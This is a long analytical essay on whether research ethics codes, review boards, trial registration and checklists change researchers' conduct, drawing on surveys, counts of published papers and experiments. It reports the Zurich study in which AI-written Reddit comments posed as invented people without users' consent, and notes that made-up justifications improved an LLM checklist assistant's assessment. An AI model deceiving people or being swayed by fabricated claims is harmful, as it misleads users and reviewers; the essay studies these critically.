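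Review board members can also have financial conflicts of interest. In 2005 Eric Campbell and colleagues surveyed members of review boards at American medical schools and teaching hospitals. A little over a third had a financial relationship with industry, such as a consulting fee, and about a third did when they repeated the survey in 2014. Behaviour seems to have improved, however. Members who had faced a study in which they had a conflict were more likely in 2014 to say that they always disclosed it, and the share who had voted on such a study fell from about a third to about a quarter.

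Throughout that time, federal rules had barred members from reviewing studies in which they had a conflicting interest. Many reviewers admitted to breaking this written rule at least occasionally. In 2005 most members with industry ties said the ties had never improperly affected their decisions. They may be right, but Shannon's objection applies to them as much as to investigators. Neither survey could show whether members with conflicts of interest let through studies that harmed anyone.

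### Measuring whether committees protect people

The Michigan researchers scored each committee on the thoroughness of its discussions, its monitoring, the changes it demanded, the consent forms it approved, and the opinions of its members and of investigators. About four-fifths of the specific indicators had no relationship with each other, and the remaining relationships were negative almost as often as positive, although one would expect a good committee to do well on several measures at once. Members and investigators did not agree on which committees were good. Investigators thought less of committees that often asked them for more information.

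Either the measures were poor or no single quality made a committee effective. In both cases, a hospital would not have learned from this survey how to improve its committee.

Research in the decades since has added little on this point. In 2011, Lura Abbott and Christine Grady reviewed 43 empirical studies of American boards. The studies contained plenty of information about how boards were organised, how long they took and how differently they could treat the same proposal, but very little about whether they protected participants. GAO found a similar gap when it examined the federal agencies in 2023. This lack of evidence does not mean that review fails, but people who say confidently that it works, or that it doesn't, are mostly relying on argument and a handful of cases.

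### Zurich and Stanford

One recent case is close to a test of advisory review. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich tested how persuasive AI models were by posting comments the models had written on Change My View, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue them out of an opinion. Some of the accounts posed as invented people, including a survivor of sexual assault and a trauma counsellor. Other comments used a model's guesses about the age, sex and politics of the person they were answering, based on that person's past posts. The forum did not allow undisclosed AI comments, its users had not agreed to take part, and the moderators learned of the experiment only after it was over.

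A university ethics committee reviewed the project in advance. According to the university, the committee warned the researchers in April 2024 that the study would be exceptionally challenging, and advised them to tell participants as much as possible and to follow the forum's rules. The advice was not binding, and the researchers went ahead. The moderators also complained that the researchers later switched to personalised arguments without going back to the committee, a kind of change that continuing review is meant to catch.

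Within a few days of the moderators making the experiment public in April 2025, the researchers decided not to publish their results and the university promised a stricter review process. The committee had not brought about either change, and the researchers had already deceived the users.

I think a committee with binding authority would probably have stopped the Zurich study, at least in that form. But a committee that has to approve or reject a study may also be more reluctant to object than one that only gives advice.

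Stanford's Ethics and Society Review has some power over researchers because the university withholds certain AI grants until applicants complete the review. American review boards look at risks to the people in a study, and the federal rule tells them not to weigh the long-range effects of applying the results, but Stanford's panel asks about those effects. Applicants must describe the risks their project could pose to society and how they will reduce them. A panel drawn from several disciplines reads the statement and may send questions.

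In 2021, Michael Bernstein and colleagues reported on the panel's first year, in which it reviewed 41 proposals. Of the researchers who answered their survey, 58 percent said the process had influenced the design of their project, and all the respondents were willing to go through it again. This is encouraging but weak evidence. People who depend on a grant programme have a reason to speak well of it, and "influenced" could mean anything from a new research plan to an extra paragraph. A better test would have judges compare finished projects from reviewed and unreviewed grants without knowing which were which.

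### What review costs

If the benefits are so hard to find, the costs need some justification. The average committee in the Commission's survey handled 43 proposals a year and spent 760 hours of its members' time on them, or about 54 hours for each of its 14 members. That leaves out the time investigators spent on forms and the delay to their studies. Investigators resented the process more than members did, and behavioural and social scientists resented it most:

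| Share agreeing, at least to some extent | Biomedical members | Biomedical investigators | Behavioural and social investigators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review is an unwarranted intrusion on the investigator | 13% | 25% | 38% |
| The committee makes judgments it is not qualified to make | 28% | 43% | 49% |
| Review has impeded research here | 26% | 43% | 54% |
| Review has protected subjects | 99% | 99% | 96% |

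The last row shows that many of the investigators who complained about delay also thought review had protected subjects to some extent, so quoting the other rows alone would be misleading. But even a small benefit would count as "to some extent," and few researchers would want to tell an interviewer that protecting subjects was a waste of time.

In *From Oversight to Overkill* (2023), the physician Simon Whitney argues that review boards delay or block research that would save lives, to prevent harms that are mostly rare or minor. Critics often cite a Michigan project in which intensive-care units used a short checklist to prevent catheter infections, and infections fell sharply. In 2007 the federal office that oversees research protections objected that the project needed fuller review, but it changed its position some months later. Infections caught during such a delay are as real a harm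 as mistreatment by a researcher, but newspapers don't report them, so officials have more reason to fear approving a bad study than delaying a good one.

Defenders of review can reply that the worst of these problems come from applying it to the wrong studies. The presidential commission made this point in 1980, when it urged the government to exempt most social science research that posed no risk of harm and did not invade anyone's privacy. The government was already considering similar exemptions and issued new rules in January 1981. A study of a hand-washing checklist, for example, need not go through the same process as a trial of an untested drug.

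Estimates of lives lost to delay are also weak because they usually start from treatments that turned out to work. Hale's committee held up her ulcer drug for six weeks without knowing whether it would heal her patients or damage their livers. A fair estimate would include the drugs that failed and count the patients who avoided them because of the delay.

Neither reply explains why committees should spend so much time on consent forms that they did not improve. In 1973, Katz and colleagues had suggested splitting the work between two groups. One, made up mainly of biomedical professionals, would review the plans. The other, which included laymen, would help any subject who wanted advice on whether to take part. Under that arrangement, the feverish man on Hale's ward could have asked someone other than her for advice, and that person could have told him about the dogs.

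## Published papers before and after a code

Committee records and interviews mostly cover the years after 1966. Published papers go back much further, so a reader can use them to compare researchers' conduct before and after a code appeared.

The reader picks some journals and some years before and after the code, writes a definition of a breach, and checks every paper against it. A second reader should code some of the same papers without seeing the first reader's answers, because frequent disagreement means the definition is too vague. The result is the percentage of papers with a breach in each year.

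That percentage may change only because authors report differently. Suppose Hale had published her ulcer study in 1955. She would have reported the dose and the number of ulcers that healed, but probably not what she told the twenty patients, because editors rarely asked. In 1980 she might have added that all patients gave informed consent. A count would show an improvement between those years even if she had explained the study to nobody either time.

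Many papers still omit ethics statements. In *Reporting ethical approval in case reports and case series*, Tran, Huan and colleagues reviewed twelve years of papers in which doctors describe one patient or a few. More than half lacked statements about consent, committee approval or the Declaration of Helsinki, though many of the doctors may well have asked their patients' permission. Editors can also distort a count. If they begin refusing papers on unethical experiments, the percentage of such papers in their journals falls, even if the researchers continue the experiments and publish elsewhere.

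### Beecher's examples and his count

Beecher's 1966 article is the best-known use of published papers as evidence about conduct. The historian David Rothman writes in *Strangers at the Bedside* that Beecher started with 17 examples, easily expanded the list to 50 and cut it to 22 for publication. According to History of Vaccines' *Vaccine Testing and Vulnerable Human Subjects*, he included studies in which researchers withheld treatment, deliberately infected people or tried surgical techniques whose effects nobody knew. Proto mentions two cases, one in which soldiers with rheumatic fever went without treatment and another in which researchers took extensive experimental X-rays of newborns. The list also included the Brooklyn cancer injections and the Willowbrook hepatitis study.

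Beecher chose these studies because they were bad, so they can't be used to estimate how common such work was. His other count gets less attention but is more useful here. He read 100 consecutive papers on human research published in 1964 in "an excellent journal", and 12 seemed unethical to him. He added that the problem would still be serious even if only a quarter of those were truly unethical.

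That would be 3 papers in 100, seventeen years after the Nuremberg Code. The sample is small, and a count of 12 would be unsurprising if the journal's true rate were anywhere between about 7 and 20 percent. Beecher was also the only judge, and he already believed that abuses were widespread. But he took the papers in order, so he could not pick the worst.

The larger problem, as with the 1962 survey of departments, is that nobody did the same count before the Code. Beecher's figure shows that unethical experiments persisted despite a published code and a profession that claimed to share its principles, but it can't show whether these had made such experiments less common. It also doesn't test the Declaration of Helsinki, which appeared only in June 1964, when most of the experiments in that year's papers must have been over.

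Beecher also found that researchers mentioned consent in only two of his original fifty examples. Some of the others may have obtained it and not thought it worth reporting. His method was better at detecting danger, because a researcher who withholds penicillin or inserts a needle into a healthy heart has to describe this for the results to make sense. He would have seen nothing wrong with a harmless study on patients who did not know they were in it, so his count of 12 may be too low as a measure of how many studies lacked consent.

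### Deception in social psychology

Deception in psychology experiments is easier to count than missing consent because researchers are less able to leave it out of their papers. If a psychologist tells students they are taking a memory test when she is studying obedience, she has to report the false story, because the experiment makes no sense without it.

The American Psychological Association (APA) published its first ethics code in 1953. The textbook chapter *Research Ethics* points out that much of the code concerns clinical matters such as fees and advertising. The 1953 version let psychologists mislead research subjects if, in their own judgment, the research problem clearly required it. In the late 1960s psychologists began to worry about the extent of this deception. Critics cited one experiment in which a drug briefly stopped people's breathing. The researchers had not warned the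 subjects because a warning would have made the experience less traumatic, and the subjects called it "horrific".

The APA's council adopted new research principles in 1972 and published them the following year. Under these principles, investigators were expected to be open and honest, and if a study needed deception, they were responsible for explaining it to the subjects afterwards, which psychologists call debriefing. Federal regulations on human research followed in 1974.

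Hertwig and Ortmann's *Deception in Experiments* found fifteen studies that had counted how often research published in journals used deception. The table covers the two leading social psychology journals, both founded in 1965. It combines figures from that paper with some that a Decision Science News blog post, *How much deception is there in social psychology?*, took from the original counts.

| Year | *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology* | *Journal of Experimental Social Psychology* |
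|---|---|---|
| 1965 | about 50% | 85% |
| 1978 | 73% | about 70% |
| 1983 | 50% | 81% |
| 1989 | about 30% | 66% |
| 1994 | 31% | 50% |
| 2002 | no figure | 54% |

The 1953 code did not stop deception from spreading. Nicks, Korn and Mainieri (1997), in *The rise and fall of deception in social psychology and personality research*, surveyed journals from 1921 to 1994 and found that deception was rare into the 1930s and increased significantly between the 1950s and the 1970s. The code may have slowed the increase, but there is no sign that it did.

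Deception did not fall quickly after the 1973 principles either. Adair, Dushenko and Lindsay (1985), whose figures the blog post quotes, found it in 58 percent of studies in 1979 and 55 percent in 1983, across three journals. In one of the 1979 studies, researchers told people they were getting a vitamin injection but gave them epinephrine, which makes the heart race. The researchers misinformed participants about its effects, had an actor behave euphorically beside them, and put off the full explanation for several weeks until everyone had taken part. They mentioned in a footnote that the medical school's ethics committee had not let them try to make people angry as well, so the committee had read the plan and allowed the rest.

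The counts also disagree. Hertwig and Ortmann put the peak of deception in the first journal in 1978. In 1995, Joan Sieber and two colleagues reported on every issue of that journal from 1969, 1978, 1986 and 1992. They found that deception had already declined by 1978, but rose again from about a third of studies in 1986 to nearly half in 1992. Ortmann and Hertwig (1998), in *The Question Remains*, cited this against a claim of steady decline.

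This is partly because researchers were counting different things. Adair's team counted active misstatements but not cases where researchers only withheld the study's purpose. Sieber's team also counted cases where people did not know they were in a study. Some researchers counted articles, while others counted the experiments within them. In 2002, Hertwig and Ortmann found deception in 54 percent of the experiments in the second journal but in 61 percent of its articles, because one deceptive experiment is enough for an article to count. If articles had come to contain more experiments over the years, the percentage of articles with deception would rise even if researchers deceived people no more often.

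### Why deception became less common

Most counts agree that deception was less common in the 1990s than at its peak. The 1973 principles could have contributed to this decline after a delay, because the students who learned them had to become the professors who ran the experiments. That fits a fall in the 1980s fairly well. The main evidence against this explanation comes from consumer research, where the APA code is also the main ethical guide. The share of articles using deception in two leading journals in that field rose from 43 percent in 1975–76 to 56 percent in 1996–97. If the code reduced deception in social psychology, it is hard to see why it did not do the same in consumer research.

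Review committees might also explain the fall in deception. According to *Exploring the Ethics and Psychological Impact of Deception in Psychological Research*, some boards significantly restricted deceptive techniques. But federally funded behavioural research had needed committee review since the 1960s, and deception was still at or near its peak in the late 1970s. The new federal rules of 1981, which came just before the fall, exempted much low-risk social research from review. Committees may have become stricter with practice, but the counts include no data on committees.

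Sieber's team thought that changes in what psychologists studied largely accounted for the declines they found in 1978 and 1986. More of the papers were about topics that psychologists can often study with a questionnaire, such as personality or how people explain each other's behaviour. This would also help to explain why the fall was smaller and less regular in the second journal, which specialises in experiments. Nicks and colleagues similarly attributed the earlier rise to the popularity of realistic, dramatic experiments and of cognitive dissonance theory, which is about the discomfort people feel when their actions and beliefs conflict. Researchers who tested that theory often tricked people into acting against their beliefs, so deception presumably declined somewhat when the theory went out of fashion.

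Psychologists also had a selfish reason to deceive people less, because subjects who expect a trick behave differently. Hertwig and Ortmann list fourteen studies of conformity, or going along with a group, that compared suspicious subjects with trusting ones. In ten of them, the suspicious subjects conformed less. In one, suspicious subjects conformed 12 percent of the time and trusting subjects 26 percent. A researcher who worried about such results might give up deception without considering the code.

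The type of deception also changed. In the second journal's 2002 volume, 87 percent of the deceptive studies gave a false purpose and 62 percent used false materials, such as a sign-up sheet that the experimenters had filled in themselves. None kept people unaware that they were in a study. Computers had partly replaced the actors of earlier decades. A false cover story on a screen is probably less upsetting than a staged seizure, so conduct may have improved more than the percentages suggest. It is unclear whether the code, the committees or cheap computers led to this change.

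Cheaper technology has also made the code's debriefing requirement harder to meet, because participants in an online experiment can close the browser early. *On the (Mis)Use of Deception in Web-Based Research*, which drew on a database of 770 studies of generosity and cooperation, reports that researchers still use deception online.

Experimental economists have effectively banned deception. Their journals strictly refuse deceptive experiments, so an economist who deceives her subjects may have nowhere good to publish. Economists also tend to believe that deception ruins experiments for everyone. The ban and the belief probably support each other, and comparing economics with psychology does not separate their effects.

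### Trial registration

Medical editors did something similar with a principle about clinical trials. A company that runs five trials of a drug can publish only the two that went well, and a researcher who measures ten outcomes can build the paper around the one that improved. Registration makes both harder, because the researcher must enter the trial and its main outcome in a public database before the first patient joins. Doctors and statisticians argued for this in medical journals for more than thirty years, according to *The ICMJE and URM*, a history of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors. Registration remained voluntary for most trials.

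In September 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose members edit several leading medical journals, announced that they would not publish unregistered trials. Researchers had until September 2005 to register trials already under way. The register had to be free to search and run by a non-profit body, and at the time only the US National Library of Medicine's ClinicalTrials.gov met these conditions.

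*Trial Registration at ClinicalTrials.gov between May and October 2005*, by Deborah Zarin, who ran that register, and two colleagues, reports that the number of entries rose from 13,153 to 22,714, or 73 percent, in about five months. This may be the clearest before-and-after result on this subject, because the jump came exactly at the deadline and nothing else of that size happened in those months. Bhatt (2008), in *Registration of clinical trials*, recalls that drug companies and researchers at first resisted registration, fearing it would be burdensome and stifle competition.

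Researchers in Japan also responded to the date. According to *Review of the registration of clinical trials in UMIN-CTR*, a Japanese register received 112 entries in September 2005 and then fewer than 40 a month until May 2008. Some drop was inevitable because the September figure included a backlog of trials already in progress. Registrations grew steadily only from April 2009, when new government guidelines requiring registration took effect.

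But Zarin's team found that 24 percent of the entries for industry trials registered during those five months left the main outcome blank. Others were too vague to hold anyone to.

Mathieu, Boutron and colleagues (2009), in *Comparison of Registered and Published Primary Outcomes in Randomized Controlled Trials*, checked whether researchers had reported the outcomes they registered. Of 323 published trials in cardiology, rheumatology and gastroenterology, 147 had been registered before the trial ended and with a clear main outcome. In 46 of those 147 (31 percent), the main outcome in the paper differed from the registered one. In 19 of the 23 cases where the team could judge the effect of the change, it favoured a statistically significant result.

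A register is much better evidence than a paper alone, because it preserves what the researchers planned. ClinicalTrials.gov also keeps every later change to an entry, and *Completeness and Changes in Registered Data and Reporting Bias* used this archive to trace changes to the entries for 152 trials published in the editors' own journals. Finding a trial's entry takes longer when the paper omits the registration number. *Transparency of Outcome Reporting and Trial Registration of Randomized Controlled Trials* reports emailing authors up to three times and then searching several registers by hand.

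Editors seem to do little of this checking themselves. In the COMPare project, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) compared 67 new trials in five leading medical journals with their registered or published plans. Fifty-eight of the papers omitted planned outcomes or added new ones without disclosure. The team wrote to the journals about all 58, and the journals published 23 of the letters. Some editors disagreed with the team about what counted as a discrepancy, so the count of 58 is probably somewhat high, but the journals had publicly endorsed the standards the team applied.

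These results fit the deterrence account well. An editor can see in seconds that a paper has no registration number, and refusal is a heavy penalty. To find a switched outcome, someone has to compare the paper with the register, which few editors or reviewers do. Researchers therefore registered their trials in large numbers, but a good many still changed what they reported. Registration may still have reduced outcome switching, and it certainly made switching easier to detect. In at least one field, compliance is weaker still for posting results. *Comprehensive Analysis of Clinical Trials Registration for Lupus Nephritis Therapy on ClinicalTrials.gov* found results for only 14.3 percent of registered trials of treatments for lupus nephritis, a kidney disease. But only 42.1 percent of the trials had finished, so up to a third of the finished trials could have had results.

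### Impact statements at NeurIPS

In 2020 the organisers of NeurIPS, one of the largest conferences where AI researchers publish, required every paper to include a statement of the work's broader impact, covering both good and bad consequences for society. Hardly any earlier papers had such a section, so the rule changed what authors wrote, but it is much less clear whether it changed their research.

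Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021), in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, found the instructions confusing. According to the conference's question-and-answer page, reviewers could not reject a paper solely because of its statement, but according to the call for papers, they could reject a paper on ethical grounds. About 9 percent of submissions lacked a statement, and authors had to add one if the conference accepted the paper.

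Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. The mean length was 169 words and the median 138. In about 10 percent of papers, the authors in effect declined to write a statement, which the rules allowed if they thought the question did not apply. That figure was 25 percent for theoretical papers and 2 percent for applied ones, which makes sense. The shortest statements were two words long ("Not applicable"). The longest, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's paper on the language model GPT-3, some of whose authors had worked mainly on the ethical analysis.

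The statements tended to emphasize benefits over harms. Ashurst and colleagues counted 4.6 synonyms of "positive" per statement and 3.6 of "negative". They called this a crude measure, since an author who mentions a use in hospitals probably means it as a benefit without using any such word. Nanayakkara and colleagues read 300 statements closely and found the same tendency. Some authors described only benefits, and one team wrote that "no one is put at disadvantage from this research". Others added a sentence near the end admitting that someone might misuse the work. The most common topics included efficiency (30 percent), bias (24 percent) and privacy (19 percent), while only 6 percent of statements discussed jobs.

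Most authors wrote the statement after finishing the research, so it could hardly have affected the questions they asked or the data they used. In a survey of 50 researchers that both teams cite, most had spent less than two hours on the statement, and some called it a burden. But 16 percent had asked someone outside the project for help. If those conversations lead a few people to plan their next project differently, a count of the 2020 statements would not show it.

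The conference also introduced ethics review that year, which had more force. Technical reviewers could flag a paper for a separate group of ethics reviewers to examine. The organisers later reported that thirteen of more than 9,000 submissions had gone through this process. They rejected four on ethical grounds and accepted seven on conditions, such as a fuller discussion of risks or the removal of a problematic dataset. Removing a dataset is a change in conduct, though a late one, and researchers who submitted other papers could not be sure that nobody would flag theirs. But the system relied on technical reviewers, most of whom had no training in ethics, to notice problems.

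In 2021 the organisers replaced the compulsory section with a checklist, saying that authors wanted more guidance and flexibility. The checklist included the question, "Did you discuss any potential negative societal impacts of your work?" Authors could put the discussion anywhere in the paper, but it now counted towards the page limit, which the organisers raised by one page to cover all the new requirements. Ashurst and colleagues pointed out that the change made the effects harder to track, because there was no longer a labelled section to collect.

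The checklist's formal requirements have since become stricter. By 2024 the organisers rejected any paper submitted without the checklist. Authors had to justify each answer briefly and confirm that their work followed the conference's code of ethics. They could answer "no" if they gave a reason. The 2025 conference kept these rules. As with trial registration, the organisers can easily check whether an author has filled in the form, but checking whether the answers are true takes much more work.

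Goldberg and colleagues' *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant* describes a 2024 trial in which authors volunteered 234 papers for a language model to compare with their checklists before the deadline. More than 70 percent of the authors who answered a survey afterwards found it useful, and about as many planned to revise their paper or their checklist answers. Authors also complained that it was often inaccurate or too strict. In a later test, the researchers found that made-up justifications improved the model's assessment of the same paper.

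## Experiments on codes, reminders and independent checks

An experiment that randomly assigns who gets a rule can separate the rule's effect from everything else that changed in the same years, which counts of published papers can't do. Few people have run such experiments on written principles, and the best-known ones did not involve doctors or patients. They studied software developers, students, researchers reporting animal studies, and Indian factories, so even sound results may apply only loosely to a researcher like Hale.

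### Showing people a code

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a computing professional society, has had a code of ethics for software development since 1972 and intends it as a basis for ethical decisions. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested whether the code influences such decisions. They recruited 63 students from a software engineering course and paid a survey company to find 105 American developers with at least five years' experience.

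Participants imagined that they had just joined a company as lead developer. The researchers randomly assigned 78 of them to read that the ACM code was the backbone of the company's culture, and showed them a short version with a link to the full text. The other 90 read only that the backbone was strong ethical standards. Everyone then read eleven vignettes, or short stories about a decision at work, most of which the researchers had adapted from questions that programmers had posted online. In one, a developer could copy company data to a personal drive to work at home, or stay late at the office. In another, the developer had to decide whether to write software that would cheat on a test, as Volkswagen's did on diesel emissions. Participants chose one of two actions or said they were unsure.

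The team found no statistically significant difference on any vignette, for students or professionals. These are the answers to three of them:

| Answer chosen | Students with the code | Students without | Professionals with the code | Professionals without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write the cheating software | 17% | 21% | 43% | 38% |
| Copy the data to a personal drive | 0% | 3% | 10% | 11% |
| First option in a dilemma about intellectual property | 45% | 47% | 71% | 50% |

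The published counts for the cheating software are labelled only A and B, but A must be the answer to write it. None of the 19 students who recognised the Volkswagen story chose to write the software, so if B meant writing it, at least 19 students would have avoided B, but only 16 of the 63 did. So about 40 percent of the professionals were willing to write it, whether or not they were shown the code of ethics.

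The professionals' 21-point gap in the last row may be due to chance, because a gap that large will sometimes turn up when a team asks two groups eleven questions. The team's analysis allowed for this.

The study was also too small to detect a modest effect. By a rough calculation, it had a good chance of detecting a difference only if the code changed the answers of about 27 in 100 professionals or about 35 in 100 students. It would probably have missed a worthwhile effect, such as a code improving the decisions of one developer in ten. The comparison group had also read that the company cared about ethics, so the experiment tested what a detailed code adds to a vague statement, rather than to no statement at all.

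Later writers have sometimes claimed more than the experiment can support. *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (2019) reports that the code had no impact on developers' "work practices", but McNamara and colleagues had only asked people what they would do. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) describes the experiment more accurately, as a test of decisions in vignettes, but calls the results "disillusioning", which seems a little strong for one small null result. McNamara and colleagues listed six earlier studies in other fields that found fewer unethical decisions where there was a code, and two that found no significant effect. Nobody seems to have published a replication of their own experiment.

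The result is some evidence against the idea that codes work by reminding people of what they believe, because a reminder should have its strongest effect just after people read the code. The experiment is a poor test of deterrence, since a hypothetical decision brings no gain or penalty. Researchers tempted by a real gain might behave worse than these answers suggest, and a code might then matter more or less than it did here.

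The Volkswagen vignette did show one sizeable difference. Of the 44 students who did not mention the scandal, 12 were willing to write the software, compared with none of the 19 who mentioned it. McNamara and colleagues suggested that news stories might influence developers more than codes do. This is plausible and would fit Beecher's preference for publicity over rules. But the students who knew the story were not a random group. They may simply care more about ethics, or may have guessed which answer the researchers wanted.

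### Reminding people of rules they already know

The example in which Hale read her department's code aloud relied on an idea that Nina Mazar, On Amir and Dan Ariely made famous in 2008. They argued that people cheat a little when they can gain from it, but only as far as they can still think of themselves as honest. If so, reminding people of a moral rule just before they have a chance to cheat should make them cheat less.

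To test this, they gave 229 people four minutes to find pairs of numbers adding up to ten in a series of small grids. Two people picked at random would receive $10 for each grid they reported solving. Half of the participants tore out the page with their work and kept it, so nobody could check their score. Before the task, some participants wrote down as many of the Ten Commandments as they could remember, and the others wrote down ten books they had read in high school. Among those who could cheat, the people who had recalled books claimed 4.22 grids on average, and the people who had recalled the Commandments claimed 2.77. The second figure was close to the scores of people who had no chance to cheat, so the reminder seemed to have eliminated cheating.

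Verschuere, Meijer and colleagues (2018), in *Registered Replication Report on Mazar, Amir, and Ariely (2008)*, repeated the experiment in 25 laboratories with 5,786 students. The original researchers supplied their materials and approved the plan, which every laboratory followed. The main analysis covered 4,674 students in the 19 laboratories that met the entry conditions or had an agreed exception. The table gives the average number of matrices reported as solved, which for the replication is a simple average across laboratories.

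| Group | Original | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| Could cheat, recalled books | 4.22 | 3.35 |
| Could cheat, recalled the Commandments | 2.77 | 3.55 |
| Could not cheat, recalled books | 3.06 | 3.24 |
| Could not cheat, recalled the Commandments | 3.12 | 3.20 |

When Verschuere and colleagues gave more weight to the more precise laboratories, students who had recalled the Ten Commandments claimed to have solved an average of 0.11 more matrices than those who had recalled books. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from 0.09 fewer to 0.31 more, which rules out a reduction close to the 1.45 found in the original study. Results varied between laboratories no more than expected by chance, and laboratories with more religious students did not find a larger effect.

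However, the students seem to have cheated very little, which left little for a reminder to reduce. Among those who had recalled books, students who could cheat claimed to have solved only 0.15 more matrices than those who could not, and that gap may have been due to chance. They also had little to gain by cheating. In a laboratory with 200 students, each had a 1 in 100 chance of being paid, so falsely claiming one extra matrix was worth about ten cents on average.

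Verschuere and colleagues also measured cheating as the original study had, by comparing how many matrices students claimed to have solved when nobody could check with how many other students had verifiably solved. Claims were 0.56 matrices higher among students who had recalled books, which suggests some cheating, and 0.83 higher among those who had recalled the Commandments. This doesn't show that the reminder reduced cheating. I wouldn't take it as evidence that the reminder increased cheating either, because part of both gaps may come from students who solved a matrix and forgot to circle the numbers.

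The result counts against the reminder version of the norms account but doesn't refute the whole account. Students listing commandments are not much like a doctor reading her own profession's rules. The 2008 paper also reported on an honour pledge, which the replication did not test. A code might also work by showing people how their colleagues behave, which none of these experiments examined.

In a related 2012 paper, Lisa Shu, Mazar, Ariely and two colleagues reported that people were more honest when they signed a declaration of truth before filling in a form than when they signed it afterward. Part of the evidence came from customers of a car insurer, who seemed to admit to about 10 percent more driving if they signed first. In 2020 the same five researchers and two others reported that they could not reproduce the effect in larger experiments. A year later the blog Data Colada published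 evidence that someone had fabricated the insurance data, and the journal retracted the 2012 paper.

Moving the signature line on a conflict-of-interest form was an attractive idea because it cost almost nothing, and a university could expect more honest disclosures without checking any of them. There is now no good evidence that this would work.

### Asking without checking

Reporting checklists are another cheap measure, and an experiment has tested them with real researchers and papers. The ARRIVE guidelines, published in 2010, list what a paper on live animals should report, such as how the researchers assigned animals to groups and whether the person measuring the results knew which animals had received the treatment. Many journals endorsed the guidelines, but authors' reporting improved little.

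Hair, Macleod and Sena (2019), in *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance*, worked with PLOS ONE, a large online journal, to randomly divide 1,689 manuscripts on animal research into two groups between March and June 2015. The journal handled one group as usual. It emailed authors in the other group that they had to complete an ARRIVE checklist, giving the page where they addressed each item, before their manuscript could proceed. In practice, staff let the manuscript proceed if authors ignored two requests. Nobody compared the completed checklists with the manuscripts. Authors, editors and peer reviewers didn't know a trial was under way.

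The journal accepted 672 of the papers. Two trained assessors then scored each one against the guidelines, without knowing which group it came from.

| Outcome | No request | Checklist requested |
|---|---|---|
| Papers meeting every item | 0% | 0% |
| Share of relevant items a typical paper met | 37% | 39.5% |
| Described the animals' living conditions, such as food and light | 52% | 74% |
| Said whether they assigned animals at random | 29% | 42% |
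| Said whether the assessment of results was blind | 19% | 19% |
| Reported a sample size calculation | 4% | 8% |

Only one of the 38 items, living conditions, improved by more than chance could easily explain. The figures for random assignment look encouraging, but the team examined them separately after the main analysis and did not test them for significance.

The request arrived after the experiments were over, so it could change only the report. An author could easily add what her mice ate, but if she had never arranged for a blind assessment, she could only admit that. This may be why reporting of living conditions improved while reporting of blinding, a more embarrassing item, did not, though random assignment doesn't fit the pattern as well. Either way, the trial measured reporting and provides little evidence about how researchers treated the animals or ran the studies.

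About nine in ten authors in the checklist group sent in the form, but their papers still missed most of the items. Some may have left items blank or given page numbers for things that weren't there, but nobody checked the forms against the papers, so we don't know. This is very close to what Meyer and Rowan called decoupling, in which the paperwork is complete but the work stays much the same. Deterrence theory would predict the same result, because a false answer carried no risk. By contrast, when medical editors refused to publish unregistered trials, authors registered thousands of trials.

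Hair and colleagues contrast their result with two cases where someone did check the papers. The Nature journals introduced a compulsory checklist with substantial involvement from editors, and reporting improved more than in comparable journals, but the journals were not randomly assigned to use it. In a more convincing randomised trial from 2011, checking papers against reporting guidelines during peer review improved the final manuscripts. So the better evidence favours having someone check papers against a checklist, at least for improving reporting.

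Manuscripts in the group with the unread checklist also spent longer in the editorial office, a median of nine days compared with six for the others. Macleod and Sena held grants from NC3Rs, the British centre that had developed the guidelines, so they had no obvious reason to want the checklist to fail. They suggested concentrating on fewer, more important items. The trial did not test the centre's revised guidelines, which came out in 2020.

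### Having a code and enforcing it

Experiments have rarely compared a code that an organisation enforces with one that it merely has. The usual source on this distinction is a 2010 meta-analysis by Jennifer Kish-Gephart, David Harrison and Linda Treviño, which combined the results of about thirty years of research on unethical choices at work. They found no detectable relationship between merely having a code of conduct and how people chose. Enforcement had a strong relationship, with people who said that their organisation enforced its code making fewer unethical choices.

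This study pooled correlations, so it is not an experiment. A correlation measures how far two things go together, such as how strictly employees think their company enforces its code and how often they admit to breaking rules. Companies that punish misconduct may also hire more carefully or have more honest managers, which could itself reduce rule-breaking. In many such studies, the same people describe both the enforcement and their own behaviour, which can produce a correlation even if enforcement has no effect on behaviour.

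Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 researchers work under the same enforcement and 20 of them cut corners. None of the 20 has been caught, so 15 of them say in a survey that enforcement is loose. Only 20 of the 80 careful researchers say the same, because most have never tested it.

| What they say about enforcement | Researchers | Of whom cut corners | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 35 | 15 | 43% |
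| Strict | 65 | 5 | 8% |

A reader of this survey might conclude that strict enforcement cuts misconduct by four-fifths, when enforcement was the same for everyone.

The finding about codes without enforcement is limited in a different way, because nearly every large company now has a code, which leaves few without one for comparison. A weak overall relationship could also hide codes that work well in some places and badly in others.

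Still, unlike the experiments, the meta-analysis covers people facing the pressures of real jobs and studies of behaviour as well as intentions. Its pattern also agrees with Hair's randomised trial, in which an unchecked request achieved little. Together they are reasonably good evidence that adopting a code and doing nothing else has small effects on average, but weaker evidence about how much enforcement would help. Deterrence explains the pattern most directly, but norms could also contribute, because an organisation that visibly punishes breaches teaches its staff that the rule is serious.

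### Who pays the checker

When work is checked, it may matter who chooses and pays the checker. The best experiment on this comes from environmental regulation in the Indian state of Gujarat. Its outcome was pollution, which independent inspectors could measure.

Since 1996, plants with a high potential to pollute had been required to send the state regulator a yearly audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, took pollution readings and wrote a report. On paper, the system had strong safeguards. Auditors needed certification every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years running, and could lose their certificates for inaccurate reports. A plant that sent no audit risked closure and the loss of its water and electricity.

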